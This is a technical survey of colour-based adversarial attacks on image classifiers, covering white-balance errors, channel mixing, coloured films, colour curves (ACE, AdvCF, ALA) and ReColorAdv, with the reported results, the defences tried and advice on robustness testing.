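The program uses 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with fitted weights that turn it into ten other versions, covering five colour temperatures and two camera styles. For a new image, it finds the 25 photographs with the most similar colours and averages their weights, giving closer matches more influence. It applies the same averaged weights to every pixel, so the change is global, but the weights vary from image to image.

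On ImageNet, this lowered the accuracy of six standard networks by 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points (11.1 for ResNet-50). These figures are averages over all ten versions of each image, with no search for damaging settings. They may understate the effect of a clearly wrong setting, because one of the five temperatures usually looks close to correct.

The method only simulates white-balance errors, so Afifi and Brown also processed 518 raw photographs of CIFAR-10 objects with different settings in Adobe Camera Raw. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fell from 79.2% with automatic white balance to 73.4% with the varied settings. Its accuracy had fallen from 93.3% to 79.7% on simulated errors in the CIFAR-10 test set. The loss of about six points on the photographs is the better estimate of how much a real camera error lowers this network's accuracy. The difference between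 the two losses doesn't prove that the simulation exaggerates the effect, because the photographs differ from CIFAR-10 in more than their processing.

Correcting the white balance before classification brought AlexNet's accuracy back up to 77.2%. Training it on simulated white-balance errors raised its accuracy on the uncorrected photographs to 78.8%, and training with a random offset in each channel raised it to 77.9%. Such offsets look little like white-balance errors, so simple affine changes can be useful in training without being realistic.

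### Mixing the channels at random

Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, let every new channel depend on all three old ones. The new red value is

R' = s · (w1·R + w2·G + w3·B) / 3 + b

Green and blue have the same form, each with its own weights, for nine weights in total. The attack draws each weight at random between 0 and 1, without using the classifier, and applies the same nine to every pixel.

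The attack tends to wash out the original colours and then add a tint. The average weight is 0.5, so with the scale s = 2 and offset b = 0 used for CIFAR-10, each new channel is on average the mean of the three old ones. If all nine weights were exactly 0.5, the yellowish green (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) would become the grey (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). For the other two datasets, s = 1 and b = 30, presumably on a scale of 0 to 255. Halving s also halves the contrast on average.

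Kantipudi and colleagues ran 30 trials, both with one set of weights for the whole test set and with new weights for each image. The table gives the average accuracy with new weights for each image. TinyImageNet has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, and Caltech256 has 257 categories of larger photographs.

| Dataset and network | Original images | Randomly mixed channels | Mixed channels, after training on such images |
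|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.58% | 75.92% | 90.89% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 92.72% | 56.46% | 88.67% |
| Caltech256, ResNet18 | 66.73% | 41.58% | 63.36% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet101 | 59.19% | 26.72% | 51.84% |

The paper's main result, a 41% fall in average accuracy, is measured relative to each network's original accuracy. The average loss across the nine combinations of network and dataset is about 26 percentage points.

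Some colour mixtures are far more harmful than others. When each trial used one set of weights for all of CIFAR-10, VGG16's accuracy ranged from 53.59% to 88.31% over the 30 trials. Setting all nine weights to 0.5 would be a useful control, because it removes the colour without adding a tint. The accuracy on those images would show how much of the damage comes from lost colour and contrast.

### Coloured films

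The colour-film attack adds a tint without mixing the channels. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Adversarial Color Film*, describe a film by its colour C and its intensity I, where a higher intensity means a less transparent film. They say that a function combines the film with the image, but they don't give its formula. The natural reading is ordinary transparent blending:

x' = (1 − I)x + IC

This is the unclipped affine rule from above, with a gain of 1 − I. Magenta is (1, 0, 1), so at an intensity of 0.4 it turns the yellowish green (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) into (0.64, 0.36, 0.52), a dull pink.

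The published results fit this blending formula better than they fit adding the film's colour to the image or treating the film only as a light filter. A black film lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 85.83% to 82.65%, and a white film lowers it to 79.44%. Blending would change the image in both cases, whereas adding black or filtering through white would leave it unchanged. This evidence is indirect, so anyone repeating the experiment should state the formula they use.

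For the main colour test, Hu and Shi used 50,000 images, 50 from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They applied 27 coloured films to each image separately at an intensity of 0.4, combining three levels each of red, green and blue. Magenta reduced ResNet-50's accuracy the most, by 36.56 percentage points to 49.27%.

Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, test several networks on what appear to be the same images. One table compares different kinds of network, and another compares ResNets of different depths. ResNet-50 appears in both tables, with the same accuracy on the original images but different accuracies under the coloured films.

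| Film at intensity 0.4 | ResNet-50, comparison of network types | ResNet-50, comparison of depths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.83% | 85.83% |
| Black | 82.65% | 71.96% |
| Mid-grey | 81.94% | 77.31% |
| White | 79.44% | 64.14% |
| Blue | 64.97% | 48.87% |
| Yellow | 63.81% | 42.97% |
| Cyan | 63.41% | 49.55% |
| Red | 62.80% | 51.83% |
| Green | 51.72% | 52.16% |
| Magenta | 49.27% | 45.33% |

Hu and Shi do not explain the discrepancy, so there is little reason to trust the exact figures. Yellow is the most damaging film in the second set, but in both sets mid-grey does far less damage than any strong colour. If the blending formula is right, every film reduces contrast by the same 40% and only the offsets differ, so most of the damage from magenta must come from its colour cast.

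The most damaging colour also depends on the network. Green is worst for AlexNet, whose accuracy falls from 71.59% to 11.60%, while GoogLeNet loses only about 12 points under cyan, its worst film. The accuracies on the original images are suspiciously high. Hsiung and colleagues report 76.1% for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, almost ten points less, so the sample may include images the networks were trained on.

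#### Choosing a film for each image

In a separate experiment, Hu and Shi searched for each image for a film that would fool ResNet-50. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate films and repeatedly recombines and randomly alters them. Each film is a string of 26 bits, eight for each colour channel and two for the intensity, which can be 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6.

In each round, the algorithm replaces the 10% of films that leave the classifier most confident in the true label. It stops as soon as a film causes a mistake. The attacker needs only query access, but the classifier must return its confidence as well as its label. Hu and Shi examined the search with a population of 100 films and 100 rounds. At those settings, one image can take 10,000 queries, ten times as many as the HSV-shift attack allows.

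The search succeeded on 95.9% of 1,000 images that ResNet-50 initially classified correctly. This success rate isn't directly comparable with the 49.27% accuracy under magenta, because the search picks a new film for each image, can use stronger films, and starts only from correctly classified images.

Hu and Shi also measured the attack's success rate at fixed intensities, but did not say how they chose the colours. The success rate rose from 15.8% at an intensity of 0.1 to 54.6% at 0.4 and 92.4% at 0.7. The blending formula leaves only 30% of the original contrast at 0.7, so a success there is weaker evidence of a flaw in the classifier.

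#### Films in front of a real camera

For the physical tests, Hu and Shi printed films and held them in front of an iPhone 6s. Indoors, 80.77% of 26 photographs fooled ResNet-50. Outdoors, 86.67% of 105 photographs of a black swan, an ashcan and a street sign fooled it. The attack succeeded on 85.19% of stop-sign photographs taken from straight ahead, 77.78% at 30 degrees and 85.19% at 45 degrees.

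These results show that the attack can survive printing and photography, but the tests covered only a handful of objects, so they can't establish how often it would work elsewhere. A clear coloured filter can only remove light, so it would behave differently from the blending formula. Magenta blending raises the red and blue of the yellowish green, whereas a clear magenta filter would mainly lower its green. The printed films, however, add some of their own colour, much as haze does.

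Hu and Shi then trained a ResNet-50 on the film images and report more than 95% accuracy on them. That is about ten points above the original network's accuracy on images with no film. They don't describe a separate test set, so the new network may have partly memorised the images.

### Camera faults and chosen attacks

An affine test can measure two kinds of weakness, depending on how the parameters are chosen. In the first set of results from the film experiment, ResNet-50's accuracy averages 68.5% over the 27 films, which estimates its accuracy under a film whose colour is unrelated to the image. Its accuracy under magenta, the worst single film for the whole test set, is 49.27%. Only the genetic search lets the attacker use a different film for each image.

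A large loss under fixed settings means the classifier can fail without an attacker, if cameras really produce those settings. The white-balance results meet this condition best. A strong magenta film is much less common, although the same network's weakness to colour casts would matter under stage lighting or behind tinted glass.

The small number of parameters also makes such failures easy to diagnose. A tester who finds that accuracy collapses when the blue gain exceeds 1.2 knows which photographs to collect and what to correct. To learn this, the tester should run a fixed grid of gains and offsets and report average accuracy, accuracy at the worst single setting, and accuracy when each image gets its own worst setting. Good results apply only to this family, since a classifier can withstand every gain in the grid and still fail under a colour curve.

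### The blind-spot attack

An affine change can also make a classifier easier to attack without causing any mistakes by itself. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) scaled and shifted images, then ran an additive attack on the results. They tested a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained on MNIST to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

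They write the rule as x' = αx + β, with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5. On the scale from 0 to 1 used here, α = 0.7 and β = 0 turn black into 0.15 and white into 0.85. Raising β to 0.15 turns black into 0.30 and leaves white at 1. They choose the values so that nothing is clipped, and people can still read the digits easily.

| α | β | Accuracy after the affine change alone | Additive success, limit 0.3 | Additive success, limit 0.3α |
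|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The last column is the fairer comparison. Lowering the contrast also shrinks the differences between digits, so an additive change of 0.3 becomes larger relative to the picture. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by reducing the limit in proportion. At α = 0.9 and β = 0, the correction removes most of the apparent effect. Adding a shift of 0.05 brings the success rate back up to 82.50%, so the brighter background seems to matter more than the lower contrast.

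The effect is weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, accuracy before the additive attack hardly changes, from 86.1% to 86.2%. The additive attack's success rate rises from 6.40% to 55.95% under the reduced limit.

Zhang and colleagues explain these results by arguing that adversarial training protects a network only near its training images, and that the affine change moves test images into gaps between them. Their measurements only partly support this. Unmodified test images farther from the training set are easier to attack, but the scaled images are hardly any farther from it than the originals, by a distance computed from the network's internal features. Either this distance doesn't capture the relevant difference, or something else makes the scaled images vulnerable.

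This network would have appeared robust if it had been tested only with gains and offsets. Anyone assessing an adversarially trained model should therefore repeat the additive attack on scaled and shifted images, and report it as a combined attack.

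## Optimising colour curves

A colour curve can lift the shadows while barely changing the highlights, whereas a gain changes both in the same proportion. Zhao, Liu and Larson built two attacks on such curves, ACE (Adversarial Color Enhancement) and its successor AdvCF (Adversarial Color Filter). Both attacks use a curve taken from a program for automatic photo retouching. AdvCF is unrelated to the coloured films of Hu and Shi, who use the same abbreviation.

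### How the curve works

ACE cuts a channel's range, from 0 to 1, into K pieces of equal width. Each piece k has a parameter θk, the amount by which the output rises across that piece. For an input x in piece k, the output is the sum of all the rises below it plus part of its own:

F(x) = θ1 + … + θ(k−1) + (Kx − (k − 1)) · θk

The slope of a piece is K · θk. If every parameter equals 1/K, every slope is 1 and the image doesn't change.

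With K = 4 and parameters (0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20), an input of 0.60 lies 0.4 of the way across the third piece, which runs from 0.50 to 0.75. The output is 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.4 · 0.20 = 0.68. The four slopes are 1.4, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so this curve raises contrast in the shadows and lowers it in the lighter half of the range.

The example works because the parameters sum to 1. Zhao and colleagues state this as a constraint in the ACE paper, along with a range of 0 to 1 for each parameter, but they don't explain how the optimiser enforces it. If the first parameter grew to 0.45 and the others stayed the same, white would map to 1.1. In the AdvCF paper, they divide every parameter by the sum of all of them, which keeps white at 1, and ACE implementations should do the same.

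With this normalisation, black always maps to black and white to white. Unlike a translucent film, a curve therefore can't tint pure black, and it never pushes a value out of range. The slopes average 1, so steepening the curve to add contrast in one part of the range flattens it in another.

In the ACE paper, Zhao and colleagues count K parameters, which suggests one curve for all three channels, but other evidence points to three separate curves. In the AdvCF paper, they write that the channels are normally processed independently. *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) also mentions green skies among the odd results that ACE can produce. A shared curve that never slopes downwards could not turn a blue sky of (0.4, 0.6, 0.9) green, because it would keep the blue value at least as large as the green. Three curves of 64 pieces give the attack 189 free parameters instead of 63. Separate curves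 can also tint greys, which a shared curve leaves grey, so a tester should report which version they ran.

### ACE: a penalty for leaving the identity

ACE looks for parameters that minimise

f(F(x)) + λ · Σ (θi − 1/K)²

The first term is the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) loss, which is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. Logits are the scores that a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. The loss falls below zero once the network makes a mistake, and it stops falling at a preset margin because a more confident mistake is of no further use. The second term penalises moving the parameters away from 1/K, and λ sets its weight.

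The curve in the example has a penalty of 0.10² + 0² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.015, or 0.075 after multiplying by λ = 5. The same curve drawn with 64 pieces would have a sixteenth of that penalty, because there would be 16 times as many terms but each squared deviation would be 256 times smaller. Adding pieces at a fixed λ therefore also loosens the limit. Zhao and colleagues found that success rises slightly with K and attribute this to the attacker's larger choice of curves, but some of the rise may come from the weaker penalty.

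The penalty limits changes in slope more directly than changes in colour. If the 32 lower pieces of a 64-piece curve have half the normal slope and the 32 upper pieces have one and a half times the normal slope, mid-grey drops from 0.5 to 0.25, but the weighted penalty is only 0.02. A curve that alternates between flat pieces and pieces of double slope moves no value by more than 1/64, yet its penalty is four times as high. ACE therefore favours broad tonal shifts over jagged ones, which helps to preserve shading.

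Zhao and colleagues chose K = 64 and λ = 5. At λ = 10 the attack was weaker than it could have been, and with no penalty some images took on unrealistic colours. They minimised the loss with Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each parameter, at a learning rate of 0.01. The search ran for at most 500 steps and ended early if it stopped making progress. Processing images in batches of 25 took about two seconds per image on one graphics processor.

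ACE was tested on 1,000 ImageNet-style images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The table gives success rates in per cent. Rows show the network that was attacked, and columns show the network that then classified the images.

| Optimised on | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.5 | 98.3 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 6.0 |
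| VGG19 | 39.5 | 11.3 | 98.5 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 46.5 | 18.5 | 15.2 | 98.4 | 5.6 |
| Inception-V3 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 12.4 | 93.2 |

ACE almost always succeeds with white-box access. Its images transfer well only to AlexNet, the oldest and simplest of the five networks, and fewer than 20% fool any of the others. The transfer figures cover only images that both networks originally classified the same way, so the second network's ordinary mistakes don't inflate them. On 600 photographs of places in 60 categories, ACE fooled three scene classifiers at least 99% of the time.

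#### Why random search fails here

Random search works well for a hue shift, but not for a colour curve with 64 pieces. When Zhao and colleagues drew the curve's parameters uniformly from 0 to 1 instead of following the gradient, the attack was much weaker, even with many more trials. Adding pieces to the curve made the gradient attack stronger and the random one weaker.

The number of possible curves grows exponentially with the number of pieces, K, so successful ones become too rare to find by chance. A random curve with many pieces also stays close to the identity, because steep and flat pieces largely cancel out. If the program rescales K random parameters to sum to 1, the output for mid-grey has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√(12K), which is 0.14 for K = 4 but only 0.04 for K = 64. Most random trials at K = 64 therefore barely change the overall tone of the picture.

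The gradient is easy to compute. In the K = 4 example, raising the first or second parameter maps an input of 0.60 to a lighter value, because those pieces lie below it. Raising the fourth maps it to a darker value, because the normalisation lowers the curve everywhere below that piece. The program combines these effects over all pixels, weighting each effect by how strongly its pixel affects the loss.

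### AdvCF: a hard limit on the parameters

A penalty makes large changes costly without ruling them out, so a test with ACE can't establish that a classifier withstands every curve up to a stated strength. AdvCF replaces the penalty with a hard bound on each parameter. Zhao and colleagues call the result an explicit filter space, and its purpose is to let a tester measure robustness as a function of the bound and of K. The attack runs as follows:

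1. Set every parameter to 1/K, which leaves the image unchanged.
2. Compute the gradient g of the C&W loss with respect to the parameters.
3. Replace θ with θ − α · g/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and α the step size.
4. Clip every parameter to the range from 1/K to ε/K.
5. Divide the parameters by their sum, apply the curve and classify the image.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the step budget runs out, and return an image that fools the classifier.

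All parameters start at the bottom of their range, so they can only rise at first. This doesn't restrict the attacker, because only the ratios between parameters matter after normalisation. The attacker can still flatten one piece of the curve by raising the parameters of the others.

The bound ε is the largest permitted ratio between the steepest and the flattest piece. At ε = 1 the curve can't change at all, so accuracy must equal the accuracy on original images, which is a useful check on the code. For larger values, the attacker raises a tone the most by making every piece below it as steep as possible and every piece above it as flat as possible. The largest possible displacement is (√ε − 1)/(√ε + 1), whatever the number of pieces.

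| Bound ε | Largest displacement | Example | Flattest possible slope at K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.06 |

Additive attacks also use ε for their limit, but the two values are not comparable. An additive limit of 8/255 allows a change of 0.03, whereas ε = 8 in AdvCF allows one of 0.48. Zhao and colleagues argue that their bound need not be tight because the filter changes similar colours in similar ways, however strong it is. That holds for smooth curves, but at ε = 16 the flattest slope maps about 16 neighbouring levels of an 8-bit image to one, which removes fine shading in that range.

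The bound scales with 1/K, so the largest displacement is the same for any number of pieces. This makes comparisons between values of K fairer than under ACE's penalty.

Zhao and colleagues tested AdvCF on Inception-V3 with the same 1,000 images and found that its success rate rises with ε and, at a fixed ε, with K. They chose K = 64 and ε = 16 for their main tests, with 100 steps at α = 1. At those settings AdvCF fooled Inception-V3 on 88.7% of the images and the other four networks on 94.9% to 99.5%. With K = 8, the attack took 25% less time and its success rate was 15% lower. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from broad changes of tone, which eight pieces are enough to produce. Random search within the same bound was far weaker, even with ten times as many trials.

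AdvCF's images also transfer better than ACE's. Of those optimised on Inception-V3, 62.1% fooled AlexNet and about 30% to 36% fooled each of the other three networks, roughly twice ACE's rates. The loose bound is a likely reason, since it allows stronger curves, which disturb every classifier more. The counting may also contribute, because the AdvCF paper doesn't repeat ACE's rule of counting only images on which both networks agreed. Without that rule, the second network's existing mistakes would count as successes.

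### Defences against curves

Zhao and colleagues adversarially trained a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 against AdvCF with K = 64, ε = 8 and 50 steps. They compared it with an ordinary network and one adversarially trained against additive attacks. They used 500 test images to select the model and the other 9,500 to measure its accuracy. The table gives each network's accuracy on original images and under four attacks.

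| Training | Original images | Additive attack | AdvCF | ColorFool | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 7.8% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.2% |
| Against additive attacks | 86.7% | 49.6% | 16.5% | 0.7% | 20.1% |
| Against AdvCF | 87.2% | 5.5% | 54.0% | 42.4% | 8.5% |

Training on colour curves raises accuracy under curve attacks from 7.1% to 54.0% but lowers accuracy on original images by about eight points. It gives no protection against additive noise, and training on additive noise gives little protection against curves. Under ColorFool, the network trained on additive noise does worse than the ordinary one. Hsiung and colleagues' additively trained networks were similarly more vulnerable to brightness changes.

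Training on AdvCF also helps a great deal against ColorFool, which shifts the colours of whole regions, but hardly at all against ReColorAdv. Zhao and colleagues think ReColorAdv's changes are more localised, which would also explain why additive training works better against it.

The 54.0% figure applies to the settings used in training. Accuracy falls when the tester raises ε or adds pieces at the same ε. A defender who reports only one setting could therefore make a network look much more robust than it is. AdvCF starts every search from the unchanged image. Random starting curves substantially strengthen the lightness attack discussed below, so they would be a sensible further check on a trained network.

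Zhao and colleagues also tried defences that process the image before classification and need no new training. They compressed the attacked images heavily as JPEGs, smoothed them with a 3 × 3 median filter, resized and padded them at random, or converted them to greyscale. JPEG compression and median filtering removed much of the effect of additive attacks, which rely on fine noise. They were less effective against recolouring, which adds no such noise. Greyscale conversion worked better against the colour attacks, although AdvCF was the most successful attack overall across the four defences. A colour curve also changes tone, and that change survives in greyscale. An attacker who knows about the conversion can include it when computing gradients, so these tests don't establish that it would stop a determined attacker.

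### Steering the curve towards a photo filter

ACE and AdvCF limit how far the curve may bend, not whether the result looks good. Both papers therefore include a version that imitates a popular Instagram filter. The program first applies the filter to the original image to obtain a target t, and then minimises

f(F(x)) + λ · ‖F(x) − t‖²

The second term is the squared distance between the attacked image and the target, summed over all pixels. The search still starts from the original image, so the whole change is a colour curve that an editor could reproduce. The result can only approximate a filter that also darkens the corners or adds a frame.

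In the AdvCF paper, Zhao and colleagues used the Nashville and Toaster filters, with λ = 0.0001. The filters alone lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%, respectively. Curves optimised to imitate the filters while attacking the classifier lowered it to 8.7% and 8.5%. Testing the filters alone is a good control because it separates the effect of an unfamiliar style from the effect of the optimisation. In this experiment, the style accounts for about a tenth of the lost accuracy.

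This version did much worse against NIMA, a network that rates how attractive photographs are. The attacks aimed to make NIMA rate 1,000 high-quality photographs as low-quality. Nashville and Toaster alone changed fewer than 2% of its classifications, and the guided attacks changed 25.6% and 39.3%. Additive attacks succeeded every time, even when they changed no channel value by more than 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. Zhao and colleagues suggest that NIMA has learned robust features for overall colour. The task is also harder for the guided attack because it must make NIMA rate a photograph as low-quality while staying close to a style that people find attractive.

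FilterFool, the attack in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020), also imitates common photo edits, such as gamma correction and detail enhancement, but it trains a neural network to produce the edited image instead of adjusting a curve. Detail enhancement depends on neighbouring pixels, so FilterFool is not purely a global colour attack. Huang and colleagues report that it took more than 100 hours in tests where their own curve attack took about five.

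Zhao and colleagues also describe a version of ACE with a separate curve for each object, so that a blanket can change colour more than the cat lying on it. This makes the picture more believable, but the attack is no longer global.

### Lightness alone, and curves that reverse

Huang and colleagues designed ALA (Adversarial Lightness Attack) to avoid strange colours. The attack converts the image to Lab, changes the lightness coordinate with a 64-piece curve, and leaves the two colour coordinates unchanged. In the first version, the curve had to rise everywhere, as in ACE. This version fooled ResNet-50 on 84.33% of 3,000 ImageNet images. Huang and colleagues report that its success rate was about 10% below that of other white-box unrestricted attacks, which may make large visible changes.

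They blame the requirement that lighter pixels stay lighter, but this can't fully explain the result, because ACE has the same requirement in each channel and reached 96.8% on the same images and network. ACE can also change hue and saturation by applying a different curve to each channel, whereas a curve that changes only lightness and must keep the order of tones has few ways to confuse a classifier.

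#### What reversal does

Huang and colleagues then allowed negative parameters, which make parts of the curve slope downwards. With K = 4 and parameters (0.45, −0.15, 0.40, 0.30), which still sum to 1, the curve rises to 0.45, falls to 0.30 and rises again to 1. Two surfaces with lightness 0.30 and 0.45 become 0.42 and 0.33, so the lighter one becomes the darker. A rising curve can strengthen or weaken an edge but can't change which side is lighter. A falling section reverses the order of lightness within its part of the tonal range, as in a photographic negative, and the order within the other sections stays the same.

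The effect is most visible on smooth shading. On a ball lit from one side, lightness normally rises steadily from the shadow to the highlight. With this curve it rises, dips and rises again, which puts a dark band across the ball. Reversal also loses information, because the inputs 0.22, 0.33 and 0.56 all map to about 0.40, so nobody can recover the original from the new image. A curve that rises everywhere can be undone, apart from rounding.

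With 64 pieces, each covers only about four levels of an 8-bit image, and a single reversed piece is barely visible. The damage comes from many reversed or nearly flat pieces together. Huang and colleagues found that their unrestricted curves produced overexposed and underexposed areas, excessive saturation and large regions of almost equal lightness. Saturation can change even though the colour coordinates stay fixed, because the same coordinates look more vivid at lower lightness.

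They argue that people accept unusual light and shade more readily than unusual colours, since moving a lamp can make a light surface darker than its neighbour. But a lamp's effect depends on where each surface is, whereas a curve reverses the same tones throughout the picture. The argument therefore supports the claim that people tolerate some reversals, but not that they would accept dark bands on a smooth wall.

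#### Random starts and limits on the damage

ALA also starts from a random curve, with each parameter drawn between −0.2 and 0.8, so on average about 13 of the 64 pieces initially slope downwards. Two restrictions are meant to keep the picture natural. The first keeps every lightness value within the original image's range. The second discourages parameters near zero, because flat pieces merge similar tones.

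Huang and colleagues tested these parts separately and together. A lower LPIPS means a smaller change from the original image.

| Lightness curve, optimised on ResNet-50 | Success on ResNet-50 | Transfer to VGG19 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising only | 84.33% | 24.37% | 0.072 |
| Rising, both restrictions | 73.96% | 13.51% | 0.039 |
| Rising, random start | 85.56% | 30.27% | 0.097 |
| Reversal allowed | 94.24% | 29.63% | 0.080 |
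| Reversal and random start | 99.04% | 63.98% | 0.195 |
| Reversal, random start, both restrictions (ALA) | 97.53% | 44.08% | 0.124 |

Reversal alone raises the success rate by ten points and hardly changes LPIPS. A random start barely helps with a rising curve, but combined with reversal it doubles the transfer rate and more than doubles the distance from the original. The restrictions then make the change smaller, but lower the success rate on ResNet-50 by 1.5 points and the transfer rate by about 20 points.

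The restriction on lightness range causes most of this drop in success. Applied alone to the rising curve, it lowers success to 73.69%, while the term against flat pieces lowers it only to 83.65%. That term rewards a large average size of the parameters before normalisation, so multiplying them all by ten satisfies it better without changing the curve. Computing the term after normalisation would fix this. Huang and colleagues print the combined objective as a maximisation, which would favour flat pieces. An implementation should instead subtract the average size from a loss that it minimises.

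On ResNet-50, ALA's images have an LPIPS of 0.124, compared with 0.297 for ACE's, so the lightness attack stays closer to the original at a similar success rate. Huang and colleagues also cite NIQE, a naturalness score computed without the original image, where lower is better. ALA scores about 29 and ACE about 42. However, NIQE is poor evidence of naturalness, because it gives the worst score, about 48, to images from an additive attack that have an LPIPS of 0.005 and look almost exactly like ordinary photographs.

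To test the attack physically, Huang and colleagues generated 16-piece lightness curves for photographs of 50 objects and arranged lamps to imitate each result. ResNet-50 misclassified the new photographs for 80% of the objects. The curves can therefore help find lighting that causes errors, but real lamps cast shadows in particular places, so the lightness changes no longer follow a single rule for all pixels.

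They also fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 6,000 attacked images together with originals. Its accuracy on images with artificial lightness changes rose from 58.93% to 62.01%. They report no comparison with a network fine-tuned on the originals alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

### When to use a curve

Curves are useful for testing how photo editing and in-camera tone processing affect a classifier. They are more flexible than gains and offsets but still interpretable. A curve with K = 8 pieces has only seven movable points between black and white, which a tester can enter in a photo editor to see which tones caused the failure. A curve with 64 pieces exposes more failures but is harder to interpret.

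AdvCF is better than ACE for a robustness test because it has a hard bound. A tester can run it at ε = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with K = 8 and K = 64, and plot accuracy against ε for each K. Running it with one shared curve as well as three separate ones shows how much of the accuracy loss depends on changing the colour balance. ACE is adequate for producing individual examples. Reversing curves can damage shading that people need to recognise an object, so they should be tested and reported separately from rising curves.

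The main limitation of curves is still that each channel's output depends only on that channel's input. If a yellow petal and a pink one have the same red value, no curve can lower that value in the yellow petal and leave it unchanged in the pink one. Changing only the yellow petal requires a function of all three channels.

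## Learning a full colour-mapping function: ReColorAdv

ReColorAdv computes each pixel's new red value from its original red, green and blue values, so it can change a yellow petal without changing a pink one. Laidlaw and Feizi use an optimiser to adjust a grid of output colours until the classifier misclassifies the image.

### The grid

A table with an entry for every 8-bit colour would have more than 16 million entries. ReColorAdv keeps entries only for a regular grid of colours and works out the rest from those. This is a 3D lookup table, which film editors also use to give footage a particular look. In RGB, the grid has 25 points along each axis, spaced 1/24 (about 0.042) apart. The output colour at each grid point is three numbers that the optimiser can change.

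Most pixel colours fall between grid points, so ReColorAdv maps them by trilinear interpolation. Each colour lies in a small cube with a grid point at every corner, and its new colour is a weighted average of the output colours at the eight corners, with more weight on the nearer ones.

Take the yellowish green (0.4, 0.6, 0.2). Multiplying by 24 gives its position in grid steps, (9.6, 14.4, 4.8). It lies 60% of the way from step 9 to step 10 in red, 40% of the way from 14 to 15 in green, and 80% of the way from 4 to 5 in blue. The weight of each corner is the product of three such shares. For the corner at (10, 14, 5), the weight is 0.6 · 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.288. Suppose the optimiser has changed the red values at the eight corners as follows:

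| Corner, in steps of 1/24 | Weight | Change in red at the corner | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 14, 4) | 0.048 | +0.02 | 0.0010 |
| (9, 14, 5) | 0.192 | +0.04 | 0.0077 |
| (9, 15, 4) | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |
| (9, 15, 5) | 0.128 | +0.02 | 0.0026 |
| (10, 14, 4) | 0.072 | +0.06 | 0.0043 |
| (10, 14, 5) | 0.288 | +0.08 | 0.0230 |
| (10, 15, 4) | 0.048 | +0.04 | 0.0019 |
| (10, 15, 5) | 0.192 | +0.06 | 0.0115 |
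| Total | 1 | | 0.0520 |

The pixel's red value rises from 0.40 to 0.452. The same weights apply to the corners' green and blue changes. Averaging the changes gives the same answer as averaging the new colours, because the weighted average of the corners' original positions is the pixel's original colour. For the same reason, a grid with no changes leaves every image as it was.

The weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so no pixel can move further in any channel than the corner that moves furthest. Limiting the changes at the grid points therefore limits them for every colour in between. The gradient is also simple, because the weights depend only on the original image and stay the same throughout the search. If a corner has a weight of 0.288, raising its red output by 0.01 raises the pixel's red by 0.00288.

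In CIELUV, the scaled coordinates should lie between 0 and 1, but some vivid colours fall outside this range. Pure red has a u of about 175, which scales to 1.375, and pure blue has a v of about −130, which scales to −0.15. An implementation needs a rule for these colours, such as giving them the same change as the nearest point on the edge of the grid.

### Running the search

The attack needs white-box access, because it follows the gradient of the classifier's error through the interpolation. It runs as follows:

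1. Convert the image to the chosen colour space, and set the output colour of every grid point equal to its input colour.
2. Interpolate a new colour for every pixel and convert the image back to RGB.
3. Standardise the image in the usual way for the classifier, using the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the dataset, and classify it.
4. Compute the loss, which is a misclassification term plus a smoothness penalty for moving neighbouring grid colours differently.
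5. Adjust all the output colours with one step of Adam, at a learning rate of 0.001.
6. Clip the change at every grid point to the displacement bound.
7. Repeat from step 2 for 300 steps in a test, or 100 during adversarial training, and return the image with the lowest loss.

Laidlaw and Feizi don't specify the starting grid in step 1, but the natural choice is the one that leaves every colour unchanged. Standardising comes after recolouring, so the bounds apply to real colours, not to the rescaled numbers that the network receives.

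The learning rate limits how far the search can move, because Adam rescales each gradient so that a typical step is at most about as long as the learning rate. A hundred steps of 0.001 can move a value by about 0.1, the whole displacement bound in RGB, but only if every step goes in the same direction. With 300 steps, the search can change direction and still cover that distance. Accuracy on an undefended network falls from 8.2% after 100 steps to 5.9% after 300. A higher learning rate may be worth trying when running fewer steps to save time.

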